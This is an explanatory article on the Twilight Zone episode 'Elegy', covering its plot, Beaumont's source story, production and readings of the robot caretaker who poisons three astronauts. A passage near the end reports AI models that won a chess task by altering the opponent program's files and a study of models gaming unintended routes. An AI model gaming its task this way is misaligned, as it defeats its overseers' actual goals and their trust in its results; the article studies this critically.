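# The Twilight Zone episode "Elegy" (1960) and its robot caretaker

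## What happens in "Elegy"?

"Elegy" is the twentieth episode of the American television series *The Twilight Zone*. CBS first showed it on 19 February 1960. Three astronauts, lost and short of fuel, land on an asteroid that turns out to be a luxury cemetery. Its caretaker, a robot that appears to be a courteous old man, gives them poisoned wine and then poses their bodies in their own ship. Charles Beaumont wrote the episode and Douglas Heyes directed it.

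*The Twilight Zone* was an anthology series, with a new story and new characters in each episode. Most of the stories had a fantastic element and a twist near the end. Rod Serling (1924–1975) created the series and narrated the opening and closing of its episodes. According to Emmy TV Legends, CBS ordered a pilot after a time-travel play by Serling drew an extraordinary amount of mail. The series began on 2 October 1959.

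Beaumont wrote fantasy and science fiction. According to the blog PowerPop, his mentor was Ray Bradbury. "Elegy" was the second of the 22 episodes he wrote for the series, by the count in Small Screen Scrawls' blog review *The Twilights Zone (1959) 1.20* (2026). He adapted it from his own short story, *Elegy* (1953), which first appeared in the magazine *Imagination*.

### The motionless town

Serling's opening narration sets the story on "the day after tomorrow", in a far corner of the universe. He introduces three lost men urgently looking for home and says that "in a moment, they'll find home." He describes this home as an experience to be felt, not a place to be seen.

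The captain is James Webber (Kevin Hagen). His crewmates are Professor Kurt Meyers (Jeff Morrow), who does most of the reasoning, and Peter Kirby (Don Dubbins), who seems the youngest and shouts the most. They were on a routine geological survey when a meteor storm wrecked their navigation equipment and threw them off course. Six months later, they have just enough fuel left to land on an asteroid. Summaries usually date the story to 2185, but according to a detailed recap by the blogger Great Books Guy, the men say they left Earth in September of that year, which would put the landing in early 2186.

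The men are 655 million miles from home, and they are about to see two suns in the asteroid's sky. These details conflict, because that distance would put the asteroid somewhere between the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn, in our own one-sun solar system. The men take readings of 20.95 parts oxygen and 78.09 parts nitrogen, almost exactly Earth's atmosphere, and the gravity and temperature also match Earth's. Kirby gets ready to go outside. In the recap on TVmaze's *Elegy* page, he points out that, whatever the risks, they have run out of options.

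The hatch opens on a farmyard. Kirby calls to a dog. A machine puzzles him and Webber until Meyers identifies it as a tractor, which people used on Earth before what he calls the Total War. The men try to get the attention of a farmer who stands gazing into the distance, but he doesn't move.

The men first guess that they have travelled back in time, because they come from the 2180s and the farm, with its tractor, looks like Earth about two centuries earlier. But there is a second sun, so they cannot be on Earth in any year.

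The astronauts then hear a band playing and follow the sound into a town. The music comes from a loudspeaker, while the musicians hold their instruments without moving. Everyone else in the town is motionless too. A newly elected mayor stands before a silent crowd posed as if cheering, a couple occupies a hotel's honeymoon suite, and a player in a card game holds four aces and a joker. The astronauts are most disturbed by how these people feel to the touch. Their skin feels like flesh, or nearly like it, which makes them hard to dismiss as waxworks.

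The men next wonder whether time runs at a different rate here, so that the townspeople are moving too slowly for outsiders to see. After looking at a grandfather clock, they conclude that time is passing normally and that something else must be holding everyone still, though the clock has no hands and it is hard to say how it could show this. They also wonder whether the whole town is an optical illusion. Still without an explanation, they decide to split up and search.

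Kirby finds the beauty contest. The winner, a plain woman, smiles at an audience that never claps. At first he humours her, calling her "your majesty" and telling her that he does not blame the judges. Then he loses his composure and screams at her to answer him. "What's wrong with everybody in this crazy place?" he shouts, according to the dialogue quoted on the fan-written wiki TV Tropes. He gets no reply and leaves. Behind him, a man in the audience turns his head and smiles.

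### What Wickwire explains

That man is Jeremy Wickwire (Cecil Kellaway), who appears when the three astronauts meet again in the middle of town. He is a plump, friendly, unhurried host. He is also the first thing on the asteroid that has moved, and the men have many questions.

Wickwire explains that the asteroid is a cemetery. Happy Glades, a mortuary company on Earth, founded it in 1973 for customers who could pay to have their dearest wish granted after death. A man who had always wanted to be mayor could have his election night for ever, and a plain woman could win a beauty contest. Meyers calls it "the place where your dreams come true after you've stopped dreaming." Each customer's embalmed body stands at the centre of a motionless scene of the life that he or she had wanted. The other figures in the scene are dummies, which Wickwire calls "human imitations". The astronauts had no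 way of telling whether they were touching a dummy or a dead person.

*Elegy story*, the episode's entry in Theme Ontology's catalogue of themes in fiction, notes that the dog is embalmed too, but nobody ever explains why.

The town is one section of the grounds. Wickwire lists Roman, Egyptian and Wild West sections, and says that the town, which represents mid-twentieth-century America, is the most popular. He says this is because it was the period of American life when "creature comforts were most abundant", and because it came before peace on Earth had become impossible.

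He wants news of Earth in return, and the men tell him that an atomic war in 1985 destroyed much of the planet and that recovery took two hundred years. Happy Glades had been open for twelve years when the war came. The reviewer in The A.V. Club's *The Twilight Zone* column was bothered that the astronauts have never heard of the company, and wondered whether the cemetery could be alien. The dates seem enough to explain why they haven't, since the war and two centuries separate them from the company's customers.

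Wickwire explains that he is a robot, or in his words a "scientific device", who is switched on only for occasional duties. He has been off for about 200 years. If the landing takes place in 2185 or 2186, he last worked around the time of the war, though he learns about the war from his visitors. He at first mistook them for people from the Happy Glades organisation. His job is to ensure peace and tranquillity at Happy Glades, and that duty extends to dealing with these visitors.

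### The wine and the wish

This conversation takes place over, or just before, a glass of Liebfraumilch, a German white wine. Wickwire proposes a toast to the travellers and drinks too. Small Screen Scrawls points out that he is not human, so the contents of the glasses do not harm him.

The caretaker asks the three men what they want most, and each says he wants to be aboard their ship and heading for home.

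Summaries of the episode differ on when Wickwire asks the men about their greatest desire. In the TV Tropes account, he serves the drinks, asks for news of Earth, and then asks about their greatest desire. Only after they answer do the men begin to fall to the floor and realise that he has poisoned them. In the Great Books Guy account, the men drink the toast, there is no antidote, and they begin to die before Wickwire asks his question "just before their deaths". The first order is the usual one in summaries and is probably right, since the quoted phrase may loosely describe the same few minutes. Neither account quotes the lines around the question, so only the film or the shooting script could confirm whether the men realise what they have drunk before or after they name their wish.

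In both, Wickwire serves the poisoned wine before he asks the men what they want.

The poison is the cemetery's embalming liquid, which Wickwire calls "eternifying fluid". It kills quickly and preserves the body, so no further treatment is needed. The astronauts feel it working and beg for an antidote. Wickwire is apologetic, but there is none. They protest that they mean no harm and ask him why he poisoned them.

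He tells them that they are men, and "while there are men, there can be no peace." (TV Tropes quotes the line with "as long as" instead of "while".) His answer has nothing to do with anything they have said or done on the asteroid. He does not accuse them of lying about their intentions or mention their wish.

The last scene returns to the spaceship, where Webber, Meyers and Kirby are embalmed at their posts with a flag beside them. They look like a crew on the way home, and The A.V. Club's reviewer thought they even looked happy. Wickwire, who arranged them himself, dusts the bodies, as he presumably does for the mayor and the beauty queen, while whimsical music plays.

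In his closing narration, Serling says the three men shared a simple wish, to be aboard their ship and headed for home. He says fate, "a practical jokester with a smile that stretched across the stars", granted it, and he does not mention Wickwire. He adds that "the wish came true, but only in the Twilight Zone."

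## How did Beaumont's 1953 story become the episode?

Beaumont kept the cemetery, the poisoned wine and the bodies posed in the ship when he adapted his 1953 story, but he changed most of the rest. In the story, the crew have no home to return to and want to stay on the asteroid. Nobody makes a wish, and the caretaker who kills them used to be human.

### The 1953 story

Beaumont's story, published in February 1953, is about five thousand words long. Project Gutenberg, a free online library, carries the text.

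Beaumont's story begins on a rocket that has drifted for three months with almost no fuel. Mr. Friden, a bored crewman, sees a city on an uncharted asteroid through a viewing screen. Captain Webber suspects a joke, then looks for himself and wonders whether they have all gone crazy. Lieutenant Peterson, who is nineteen, sees a herd of cows and asks whether to get the weapons ready.

Six of the original thirty men remain. They left Earth to escape what people were calling the Last War, in which someone was going to set off an "X-Bomb", and tried Mars first. The crew laughed at the Martians, a man named Appleton pulled a gun, and the Martians threw them out. Friden blames the deaths on the Martians and "our own difficulties", which seems to mean that the crew also fought each other. Webber notes the irony that they flew away from one war and began others as soon as they were off the ground.

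The rocket lands in a park and scorches it, just missing an embalmed man with a book. Mr. Greypoole, the caretaker, a little man with thin hair, steps out of the trees and asks the crew whether they aren't a bit late, or early. He talks as if they had brought a new load of bodies, which he calls Guests, and later says he took them for men from Happy Glades. He leads them to a house with lace curtains and lavender wallpaper and goes to fetch some wine.

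While he is out of the room, Webber sends four of the men to look around. Mr. Chitterwick, who broke his glasses in the landing, gropes his way into a butcher's shop, puts his hand on raw meat and treads on a motionless man's toe. Mr. Milton finds a temple full of worshippers lying face down. Mr. Goeblin opens the door to an operating theatre, where surgeons with saws stand over a smiling patient. Peterson points his gun at a man on a library ladder, climbs up, prods him, looks into his eyes and hurries down.

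Greypoole returns with glasses of apricot wine. He says the others can drink theirs later and chats about a Mrs. Dominguez, who asked to spend eternity in the bird-house of a zoo. He sips his own drink while Webber and Friden empty theirs. Webber explains who they are and what was happening on Earth only afterward, as they walk around the grounds. When he adds that they intend to live there, Greypoole tells him they could not possibly fit in, because the place is a cemetery.

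Greypoole serves the poisoned wine before he hears about the war, Mars or Appleton's gun, and before anyone tells him that the men want to settle. Great Books Guy (2021) reverses the order, saying that Greypoole leads the crew back to their ship and then slips them the wine.

The crew take Greypoole prisoner and read a company pamphlet that Friden has found. It advertises Happy Glades' after-life on Asteroid K7 and repeatedly prints the word "permanence" in capitals. Greypoole explains that his employer, Mr. Waldmeyer, bought the asteroid because new bombs had made every grave on Earth unsafe and because he feared that cremation societies would hurt the undertaking business. Greypoole winces when Webber replies that Earth has had no cemeteries for years and now uses communal furnaces.

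### Greypoole's reasons

Greypoole was head caretaker at Happy Glades, with a bad stomach, a bad liver and heart palpitations, when he let the company "change" him. It worked on his body with machines and pumped it full of fluids, but left much of the old Greypoole intact. By the time he reached the asteroid he was, he says, "almost, you might say, a machine myself!" A film around the asteroid seals in its climate, and whenever a ship breaks through the film, he wakes and carries out his prescribed duties.

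The caretaker explains himself on the way back to the rocket. He tells the crew that Happy Glades has never had wars, hatreds or prejudices. They left Earth to get away from such things, but from the moment of departure they fought, killed, and mocked a people who were not like them. He asks how they can ask to begin life here. The charge is fair, and Webber made most of it himself before they landed. But it can't have been the caretaker's motive for serving the wine that makes the men ill almost as soon as he finishes speaking, because he served it before he knew any of this.

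It is harder to say why Greypoole serves the wine. Before offering it, he stares carefully at each man and shakes his head. When Webber later asks why he bothered with so many questions, he murmurs that "a good machine checks and double checks". And when he concedes that he may have misjudged the survivors, he corrects himself and says that Happy Glades misjudged them. This suggests that the company decided in advance what should happen to strangers, and that Greypoole recognises strangers at once and asks his questions afterwards as a check. If so, he is only being polite when he tells Webber he had taken them for company men. He may instead give everyone the same wine, but then it is hard to see how any of the delivery crews got home. Beaumont may not have worked out the reason himself.

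Greypoole is sorry for what he does. Once the men are aboard and in pain, he wishes that he "had been allowed more latitude". He says he has no more choice in the matter than the sealing film does, and complains that the company left him with human emotions. These emotions make him apologise but don't change his actions. He tells Webber that "a machine is a machine", that it is geared to its job, and that his job is to retain permanence at Happy Glades.

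Greypoole's calendar and communications system have both stopped working, and when the crew arrived he hoped one of them could fix the calendar. In the same speech, he concludes that Waldmeyer arranged for both to stop when "his worst fears finally materialized", by which he presumably means the war. Greypoole calls this kind, perhaps because it spared him from knowing that no more Guests would come. The timeline is unclear, since Webber left Earth only months ago, before he could know whether the bomb had gone off, yet he tells Greypoole that everyone connected with Happy Glades has been dead for ages.

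The men ask for a place to begin again. They have no women with them, because Webber thought women too weak to last the journey, but they have brought "eggs and machines". A reviewer at the book blog Schlock Value, who read the story in a 1974 schoolbook, assumes that the crew had no plan to repopulate. The schoolbook version took up about five pages, and its editors may have cut the lines about the eggs and machines.

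Nobody asks the crew for a wish. The closest Greypoole comes is a courtesy they hadn't asked for. After the poison has begun to work, he checks that they don't dislike their ship, then tells Webber to send the men to the stations "they would most prefer". Webber orders Chitterwick to the galley, Goeblin to the engineering chair, Friden to the navigator's room and Milton to the pilot's chair. Webber seems to have understood by then what is happening, and he has apparently lied to his men about an antidote to get them up the ladder. He leans on Greypoole's arm, walks to the open airlock and dies looking out at the city.

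Afterwards, Greypoole straightens and dusts the cabins, then goes home and washes the glasses. He sits down in a leather armchair and stops moving, like everyone else on the asteroid.

### What changed for television

Beaumont cut the crew from six men to three, which probably saved money and time in a half-hour programme, and he also removed their history. In the episode, Webber's crew haven't killed anyone or insulted any Martians, and The A.V. Club's reviewer calls them "three basically innocent guys". Wickwire can therefore object only that they are men, whereas Greypoole, the caretaker in the story, could point to what his visitors had done.

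The episode moves the war from the near future to the distant past. In the story, the X-Bomb may or may not have gone off, and Webber pleads to stay because he has nowhere to return to. In the episode, Earth has had time to recover, so the astronauts have a home they can wish to be on their way to. Wickwire therefore kills men who would be glad to leave, whereas the men Greypoole kills in the story want to settle in his cemetery.

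Beaumont changed Greypoole, who is part man and part machine, into a robot named Wickwire. He cut the illnesses, the operation and the grievance about leftover feelings. Like Greypoole, Wickwire is apologetic, but viewers have no reason to suppose that somebody inside him would have preferred to act otherwise. Beaumont also dropped the sealing film that wakes Greypoole.

The caretaker's duty changed from permanence in the story to peace in the episode. Permanence mainly means keeping things as they are, so six settlers with a farm to run would spoil it however gently they behaved. (The rocket has already ruined one customer's park, and Greypoole frets about that from the start.) Peace depends on how people behave, so a robot that must protect it has to judge its visitors. Beaumont's concern with peace was already in the story, where Greypoole's speech to the crew is all about war and hatred,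 though he uses the word "permanence" to describe his job.

The episode also has Happy Glades sell only fantasies, whereas in the story it mostly copies the surroundings its customers enjoyed while alive. A Mr. Conklin, who ran a large firm and loved his work, sits in an easy chair on the twentieth storey of a duplicate of his office building, with imitation staff on the floors below. Mrs. Dominguez and her zoo are closer to a fantasy, but Greypoole mentions her as the exception in a shipment of people who preferred ordinary things.

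That change prepares for the last one, in which Wickwire asks the astronauts to name their greatest wish, the thing Happy Glades used to sell its customers. The question probably grew out of Greypoole's remark about preferred stations, and it gives Serling his closing joke about fate. It also lets viewers think that the robot kills because he takes a wish too literally, a reading the original story does not allow.

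Beaumont also changed when the caretaker appears. In the story, Greypoole arrives within minutes of the landing and talks almost constantly, so readers can suspect him before they see any sign of a crime. In the episode, Wickwire stays hidden until the astronauts have searched the town and run out of theories.

### Ray Bradbury and "Mars Is Heaven!"

According to Roger Anker's memorial profile in Twilight Zone Magazine (1989), Beaumont was seventeen when he met Ray Bradbury, then twenty-six, in a Los Angeles bookshop in the summer of 1946 and began talking to him about his comics collection. Bradbury later read Beaumont's early stories and encouraged him through some hard years. In 1952 Beaumont was working in the music department at Universal, running a machine that copied film scores. "Elegy" came out before he became a full-time writer, which he did after Universal fired him in June 1953.

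Bradbury worked on a draft of this story, according to Beaumont's friend William F. Nolan, who reprinted the story with a note on its origins in the anthology *A Sea of Space* (1970). *2016 Halloween Countdown #25*, by the blogger JP (2016), quotes the note. Nolan called the story one of Beaumont's first in science fiction, written well before it was published and while Beaumont was still under Bradbury's influence. Beaumont had told him that Bradbury had "worked over a rough version" and that "there may be a few Bradbury lines still buried in it." Nobody seems to have identified any such lines. Bradbury told Anker that he could see "carry-overs" from his own work in Beaumont's writing in general, and thought them inevitable because the two men spent so much time together.

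The Bradbury story people usually mention is "Mars Is Heaven!", which appeared in *Planet Stories* in 1948 and later became a chapter of *The Martian Chronicles*. An expedition lands on Mars and finds a small American town of the 1920s, where dead friends and relatives greet the crew. That night, the captain realizes that telepathic Martians have copied the town from the men's memories to put them off their guard. The Martians kill him and his crew before he can warn anyone.

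JP thinks Beaumont borrowed from Ray Bradbury's "Mars Is Heaven!" and made the story his own with dark humour. The A.V. Club's reviewer thought the episode resembled "a deleted entry from The Martian Chronicles", but not closely enough to call it plagiarism. A few paragraphs into Beaumont's story, Schlock Value's reviewer was sure it was "Mars Is Heaven!", but later admitted to being completely wrong.

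In both stories, a crew far from Earth finds a homely place that cannot be there, gets a friendly welcome and then dies. But Bradbury's Martians make their town as bait for the men who land there. Happy Glades was built for paying customers long before Webber's rocket arrived, and nobody lured him to it. Bradbury's men die because they believe in the place, whereas Webber's are suspicious almost from the start and drink the wine anyway.

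### Filming a town that does not move

Douglas Heyes had directed one earlier episode of the series, "And When the Sky Was Opened", and went on to direct nine in all. For the tableaux in "Elegy" he used living people instead of dummies. The dead and their imitation companions were played by about three dozen extras, many of whom had worked on the film *Around the World in Eighty Days* (1956). According to Great Books Guy, each extra received $22.05, and only Luke Saucier, who was also an alligator wrestler, worked for more than a day.

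People cannot stand perfectly still for the length of a shot, particularly in a crowd. Heyes asked for slow camera pans and kept the three astronauts moving so that swaying in the background would be harder to notice. This only partly worked, and JP points out that several figures visibly move. Heyes used mannequins in "The After Hours", the next episode he directed about motionless figures.

Most of the episode's sets, costumes and props came from earlier productions. The town street stood on an MGM backlot and took its name from *Meet Me in St. Louis*. The spacesuits came from *Destination Moon* (1950), and the equipment inside the ship from *Forbidden Planet*. The staircase where the mayor greets his supporters had been part of an army hospital lobby in "The Purple Testament", which CBS showed a week earlier.

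Beaumont's teleplay included a tableau of a motionless car race, but Heyes replaced it with the beauty contest, which annoyed Beaumont. JP describes the contest as a last-minute addition to the script. The race was only in the teleplay, although Great Books Guy places it in the original short story. Anker writes that Beaumont and Nolan went to their first sports car race in February 1955, two years after the story came out, and were soon competing at weekends. This interest may explain why Beaumont wrote a race into the script a few years later and minded losing it. Heyes may have had a practical reason for the change, since viewers could easily mistake motionless racing cars for parked ones.

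The production hired Cecil Kellaway, a character actor from Cape Town who was nearly seventy, to play Wickwire. He had an Academy Award nomination for *The Luck of the Irish* (1948) and had once turned down the part of Santa Claus in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Kellaway earned $2,000, while Jeff Morrow, who played Meyers, earned $1,750. The extras earned $22.05 each, and their combined pay was less than half of Kellaway's fee.

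The blogger Great Books Guy traces the caretaker's new name, Wickwire, to Charles Wickwire, a wire manufacturer from Cortland, New York, and treats it as one of Serling's references to the region where he grew up. If so, Serling, not Beaumont, renamed the caretaker, who is called Greypoole in the story. This is possible, but the blogger offers no evidence beyond the name.

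## Does Wickwire kill because he takes a wish too literally?

Wickwire probably doesn't kill because he takes a wish too literally. He uses the astronauts' wish to decide how to pose their bodies, but he has already served the poison when he asks what they wish for. When the dying men ask why, he talks about peace and doesn't mention the wish. If he takes anything too literally, it is the instructions his makers gave him.

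### What the company promised and what the men asked for

Happy Glades promised its customers what Great Books Guy calls eternal peace. They chose it while they were alive, and nothing suggests that the company hastened any of their deaths, which it did not need to do to fulfil a wish such as being elected mayor.

The robot caretaker's duty to ensure peace and tranquillity on the grounds comes from the company's instruction rather than a customer's wish. The dead customers may benefit from it, but it also affects people who never bought a plot, such as the three lost astronauts.

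The stated wish is the astronauts' alone, and they give it in answer to a friendly question from an old man with a bottle of wine. They have never heard of Happy Glades, so they don't realise that answering the question is how its customers order a funeral.

Summaries tend not to separate the men's wish from the poisoning. Under the heading "Be Careful What You Wish For", TV Tropes says Wickwire asks the men for their deepest request and then grants it "through some potent poison", as if he used the poison to carry out the request. But the plot summary at the top of the same page says he serves the drinks before he asks. Theme Ontology says the men tell Wickwire their wish and he "then" embalms them. That order is correct, but readers could easily take "then" to mean "therefore".

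### The case for the literal reading

The best evidence that Wickwire kills because he takes a wish too literally is Serling's closing narration, in which he tells viewers that the men got their wish "with just one reservation". Theme Ontology lists an ironic twist of fate among the episode's major themes because of that narration.

The final scene also fits this reading. Wickwire could have put the three bodies anywhere on the asteroid, including its Roman section, but he carried them back to their ship and sat them at their posts because that was where they had asked to be. The asteroid exists to grant wishes to the dead, and a robot built to look after such wishes might not understand that living people usually want theirs granted while they are alive. When he asks the men what they want most, he may be asking how they would like to be displayed.

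That explains the tableau well, but it doesn't explain the wine.

### The case against

The men's wishes didn't cause their deaths, because no answer could have saved them once they had drunk the wine. If Kirby had asked for a steak dinner, Wickwire would presumably have sat his body at a table with a steak in front of it. If Webber had asked to live to ninety, he would still have died, and Wickwire might have placed a birthday cake beside his body.

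This argument depends on the order of events in the scene, which comes from written accounts. Even if the film shows Wickwire asking the men for their wishes before he pours the drinks, he still gives peace as his reason for killing them. In the 1953 story, Greypoole kills six men without asking anyone for a wish.

Wickwire also doesn't grant the astronauts' wish literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as a payment from the factory where a machine has just killed his son. The wish comes true in a horrible way, but the money is real. The astronauts asked to be aboard their ship and heading for home, so a robot that took them literally would have had to launch it. Instead, they are aboard a ship that stands on an asteroid with no fuel. (In the TV Tropes version they ask to return to Earth, which is even further from what they get.) They get only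 a picture of their wish, like the plain woman who never really won a beauty contest.

### Wickwire's reasoning

Wickwire never sets out a full argument. But his remarks, together with what he knows about the men, suggest one that runs roughly like this:

- The cemetery must stay at peace.
- Living men bring no peace.
- These men have no fuel, so they cannot leave.
- Embalmed men disturb nothing.

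He therefore embalms them.

Wickwire's job is to keep the cemetery at peace, but oddly, there seems to be nobody left to do it for. The customers can't hear anything, and the company and the relatives are presumably gone after the war and two centuries. The A.V. Club's reviewer asked who all of this is for, and doubted that the place gets any visitors, given how Wickwire treats outsiders. The duty is a strange reason to kill, though it may still count for something, since people do carry out the wishes of the dead.

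The claim that living men bring no peace is the weakest of the four. The atomic war supports it, but the men who tell Wickwire about the war also tell him that Earth has recovered. They were on a peaceful geological survey, and they have spent six months lost together in a small ship without killing one another. On the asteroid, the worst thing any of them has done is shout at a dead beauty queen.

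Wickwire himself also contradicts the claim that living men always ruin the peace. He says the mid-century American town comes from a time before peace on Earth became impossible, so peace was once possible even with a great many living men. Somebody also had to build the town and deliver the bodies. Living people had apparently visited before, since Wickwire at first took the astronauts for people from the company. If the claim were true, each delivery by the company would also have ruined the peace.

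Schlock Value's reviewer disliked the same idea in the short story, that humans can never stop killing one another. The reviewer thinks a vast amount of violence would go away if everybody could live well without struggling for it. The three astronauts would be a fair test of that, since they would have a whole town to share and no obvious reason to fight over the houses.

The astronauts really are short of fuel, and in Great Books Guy's account they explain this to Wickwire. He doesn't give it as a reason in any of the lines that reviewers quote, but the argument depends on it, because otherwise he could have let the men leave and gone back to sleep. Nobody seems to ask whether the shortage could be fixed. Company ships must once have come and gone, so there might be some fuel left somewhere. The astronauts want to leave and Wickwire wants the place to himself, so they should have looked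 for it together.

The embalmed men disturb nothing, but showing them on their way home requires Wickwire to keep a spaceship beside a twentieth-century farm, where it probably spoils the scene. He may have had no way to move it. The three astronauts' disappearance could also bring a search party, and then he would have more living men to deal with.

Even if all four claims were true, they would show only that embalming the men would keep the cemetery peaceful. To conclude that he should do it, Wickwire also has to assume that the men's lives matter less than the peace, or not at all. He never says so. He apologises, which suggests he knows that the men mind dying, but he carries on.

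### What he means by "peace"

The argument sounds better than it is because it uses "peace" in three senses. In a cemetery, peace means quiet. When Wickwire says there can be no peace while there are men, he seems to mean the absence of war. The peace he gives the astronauts is death, as in "rest in peace."

If "peace" means complete quiet, Happy Glades already lacks it, because a loudspeaker is playing band music in the street. The three men could also keep their voices down if Wickwire asked them to. If it means the absence of war, the crewmates are already at peace, and Wickwire has nothing to prevent. If it means death, living men bring no peace simply because they are alive. Wickwire's duty would then be to make sure that nobody on the asteroid is alive, which isn't what people usually mean when they ask a caretaker to keep a cemetery peaceful.

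Great Books Guy connects the episode with George Santayana's remark that "only the dead have seen the end of war", which links war and death as the episode does. Santayana was making a gloomy comment about the living, but Wickwire acts as if the remark were an instruction.

### Four things he could have done

The following ranking is only an illustration, since neither the episode nor its critics have Wickwire compare his options. Suppose he could let the three men live in the town, confine them to one house, try to contact his makers, or embalm them. Suppose also that the last surviving man would live another sixty years. They are all men, so they would have no children.

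| Action | Effect on the stillness | Rank by lasting stillness alone | Rank with the visitors' lives counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embalm them | A few minutes of disturbance | 1 | 4 |
| Confine them to one house | Up to sixty years of movement, all in one place | 2 | 3 |
| Contact the makers | Movement while they wait, then perhaps another ship | 3 | 1 |
| Let them live in the town | Up to sixty years of movement anywhere | 4 | 2 |

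The order of the middle options is debatable. For example, a quick rescue would disturb the cemetery less than sixty years of house arrest. Contacting the makers may be impossible, since they are probably dead and summaries of the episode don't mention a transmitter. If so, letting the men live in the town becomes the best choice once their lives count. Either way, embalming them drops from first place to last.

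The visitors' lives don't have to count for much to change the result. Letting the men live in the town would cost at most sixty years of disturbance, or twenty years for each life saved. Wickwire has just spent about two hundred years switched off, and the customers paid for eternity, so twenty years is very little. If he confined the men to one house, the cost would be smaller still. He can prefer embalming only if a human life is worth almost nothing to him. (It's fair to wonder what the men would eat in a place where even the dog is embalmed. If they were going to starve within weeks, he would be taking less from them, but he would also have only weeks of disturbance to put up with.)

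### Is he passing judgment on humanity?

The main alternative to the literal reading is that Wickwire kills because he condemns the human race. Theme Ontology comes close to this view. Its entry lists ten themes, and the leading one is "kill all humans utopia", because Wickwire explained that peace could come only from removing humans. "The instinct for violence" is a major theme, while "be careful what you wish for", which fits the literal reading, is a minor one.

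Wickwire seems to take the wish too literally, but "kill all humans" overstates his aim. He kills three men who have landed in his cemetery and apparently does nothing about the people on Earth.

Wickwire doesn't behave much like a judge, although he has a low opinion of people and his last explanation is about men in general. In the TV Tropes summary he asks for news of Earth while he is serving the drinks, so he can't have waited for the news before deciding what to put in them. He probably already held his opinion of people when the astronauts arrived. It sounds like something a company that sold graves far from Earth would have wanted its staff to tell customers. His punishment would also be an odd one, because he gives the astronauts a free service that rich people used to pay for.

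The A.V. Club's reviewer gives both explanations, writing that Wickwire murders the men to stop them disrupting a perfectly still cemetery and that he tells them they must die because there is no peace where man is present. The two are compatible if Wickwire is predicting that living people will disturb the cemetery. That prediction gives him a reason to kill only because his duty is to prevent disturbances.

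### Wiener's warning and a game of chess

The mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning about automation fits the caretaker's duty much better than it fits the wish. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed out that magic grants wishes literally in stories such as "The Monkey's Paw", and argued that machines could cause the same kind of trouble. For example, a bottle factory programmed only to maximize production might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener wrote that when people cannot easily interfere with a machine after starting it, they had better be sure that its purpose is what they really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it." He gave the lecture on which the article was based on 27 December 1959, and *Science* published the article on 6 May 1960. CBS showed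 "Elegy" between those dates, but there is no sign that either work influenced the other.

Wiener was mostly worried about machines that act too fast for their owners to stop them. Wickwire acts slowly, but nobody can correct him because the people who might have done so are dead. It's also unclear whether his makers gave him the wrong purpose by accident. He has an embalming fluid that works by mouth, even though the company's customers were already dead and a robot would have little use for wine. He may have thought of putting the fluid in the wine himself. But if the company supplied it for trespassers, he is doing exactly what his makers wanted, and the fault lies in their intentions rather than their wording.

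Present-day AI systems sometimes follow the letter of an instruction in ways its author didn't intend, which researchers call specification gaming. Model Medicine's *Specification Gaming* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Bondarenko and colleagues told AI models with access to the computer's command line to win a game against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 changed the chess program's data files instead of playing moves. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, in which models could score well by doing something unintended. Every model they tested did so at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least.

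Like Wickwire, the chess models carried out a short instruction in a way that most people would rule out without being asked. But the researchers clearly wanted a game of chess and were still there to see that they hadn't got one, whereas nobody is left to tell Wickwire what "peace" was supposed to mean at Happy Glades. Wickwire also does his whole job thoroughly, including the dusting, while the models avoided the work of playing.

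## How has the episode been received?

Reviewers have mostly liked "Elegy", though few treat it as one of the best episodes of *The Twilight Zone*. They tend to praise Cecil Kellaway's Wickwire and the last scene, and to complain that the actors playing the dead move. They disagree about whether the whimsy helps and about what the story means.

### The first broadcast

The series was doing well when CBS aired "Elegy". In his history *The Twilight Zone Companion* (1982), Marc Scott Zicree says critics praised the series and nearly twenty million people watched each week. Its first season was secured nine days before "Elegy" aired. The series later won three Hugos, which science fiction fans vote on, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Twilight Zone, The*.

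It is hard to say how "Elegy" was received in 1960, because no review or viewer's letter from that year seems to have turned up, and later critics don't quote any. Newspapers may have seen little reason to review the twentieth episode of a series they had already covered.

### Swaying corpses and jaunty music

Zicree faulted the visible movement of the actors playing the motionless figures. The A.V. Club's reviewer, who doesn't usually notice such slips, spotted blinks and wobbling hands and objected, with good reason, that they remind viewers they are watching extras. The stillness is meant to seem mysterious, then spooky, and finally horrifying, because Wickwire kills three men to preserve it.

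Other viewers mind the movement less. One IMDb user, who calls the episode a favourite of the first season, finds watching the extras try to hold still even more fun than the mystery. JP thinks the movement "somehow adds to the creepiness", but doesn't say how. Perhaps a figure that sways a little is creepier than a waxwork because it might be alive and unable to speak. That would only work until Wickwire explains that the figures are corpses, after which the swaying just looks like a mistake.

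Reviewers also disagree about the whimsy. The A.V. Club's reviewer found the "this is wacky!" music irritating, and thought it odd to play a triple poisoning almost for laughs a week after "The Purple Testament", a grim episode about a soldier who sees death in other men's faces. (Both episodes got a B+.) B-Movie Cat's *The Twilight Binge #020* (2021) defends the mixture on the grounds that the silly scenes put viewers at ease, which gives the later murders more force. But Kellaway could probably have put them at ease without the music. Zicree credits him with keeping the episode from becoming morbid, and The A.V. Club's reviewer attributed its success largely to him.

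Small Screen Scrawls was less favorable, finding the episode weird and the characters not very interesting. The reviewer would have preferred a horror story in which Wickwire reveals his intentions in the opening minutes and then traps the men one by one. Beaumont's 1953 story is a little closer to this, since its caretaker appears soon after the landing. The change would remove the episode's puzzle, which the IMDb user listed first among the reasons for liking it.

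The A.V. Club's reviewer and TV Tropes mock the astronauts for splitting up in a creepy, motionless town. The decision is silly, but it doesn't affect their fate, because Wickwire poisons them after they regroup.

The last scene has made the strongest impression. The A.V. Club's reviewer could not think of another episode with an ending so "viscerally unpleasant", and attributed this to seeing people turned into objects and their deaths into a gag. In October 2016, JP ranked the scene 25th in a countdown of the series' 31 most frightening moments, under the title "New Additions to the Collection".

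### Where the cemetery came from

The A.V. Club's reviewer thought Wickwire's explanation was a great idea with details that "don't quite mesh", mainly because the cemetery's link to Earth is unclear. The reviewer assumed that Happy Glades had been in business for a very long time, so men from Earth should have heard of it. But its customers lived two centuries before the astronauts, with a war in between, and few people today could name an undertaker from the 1820s.

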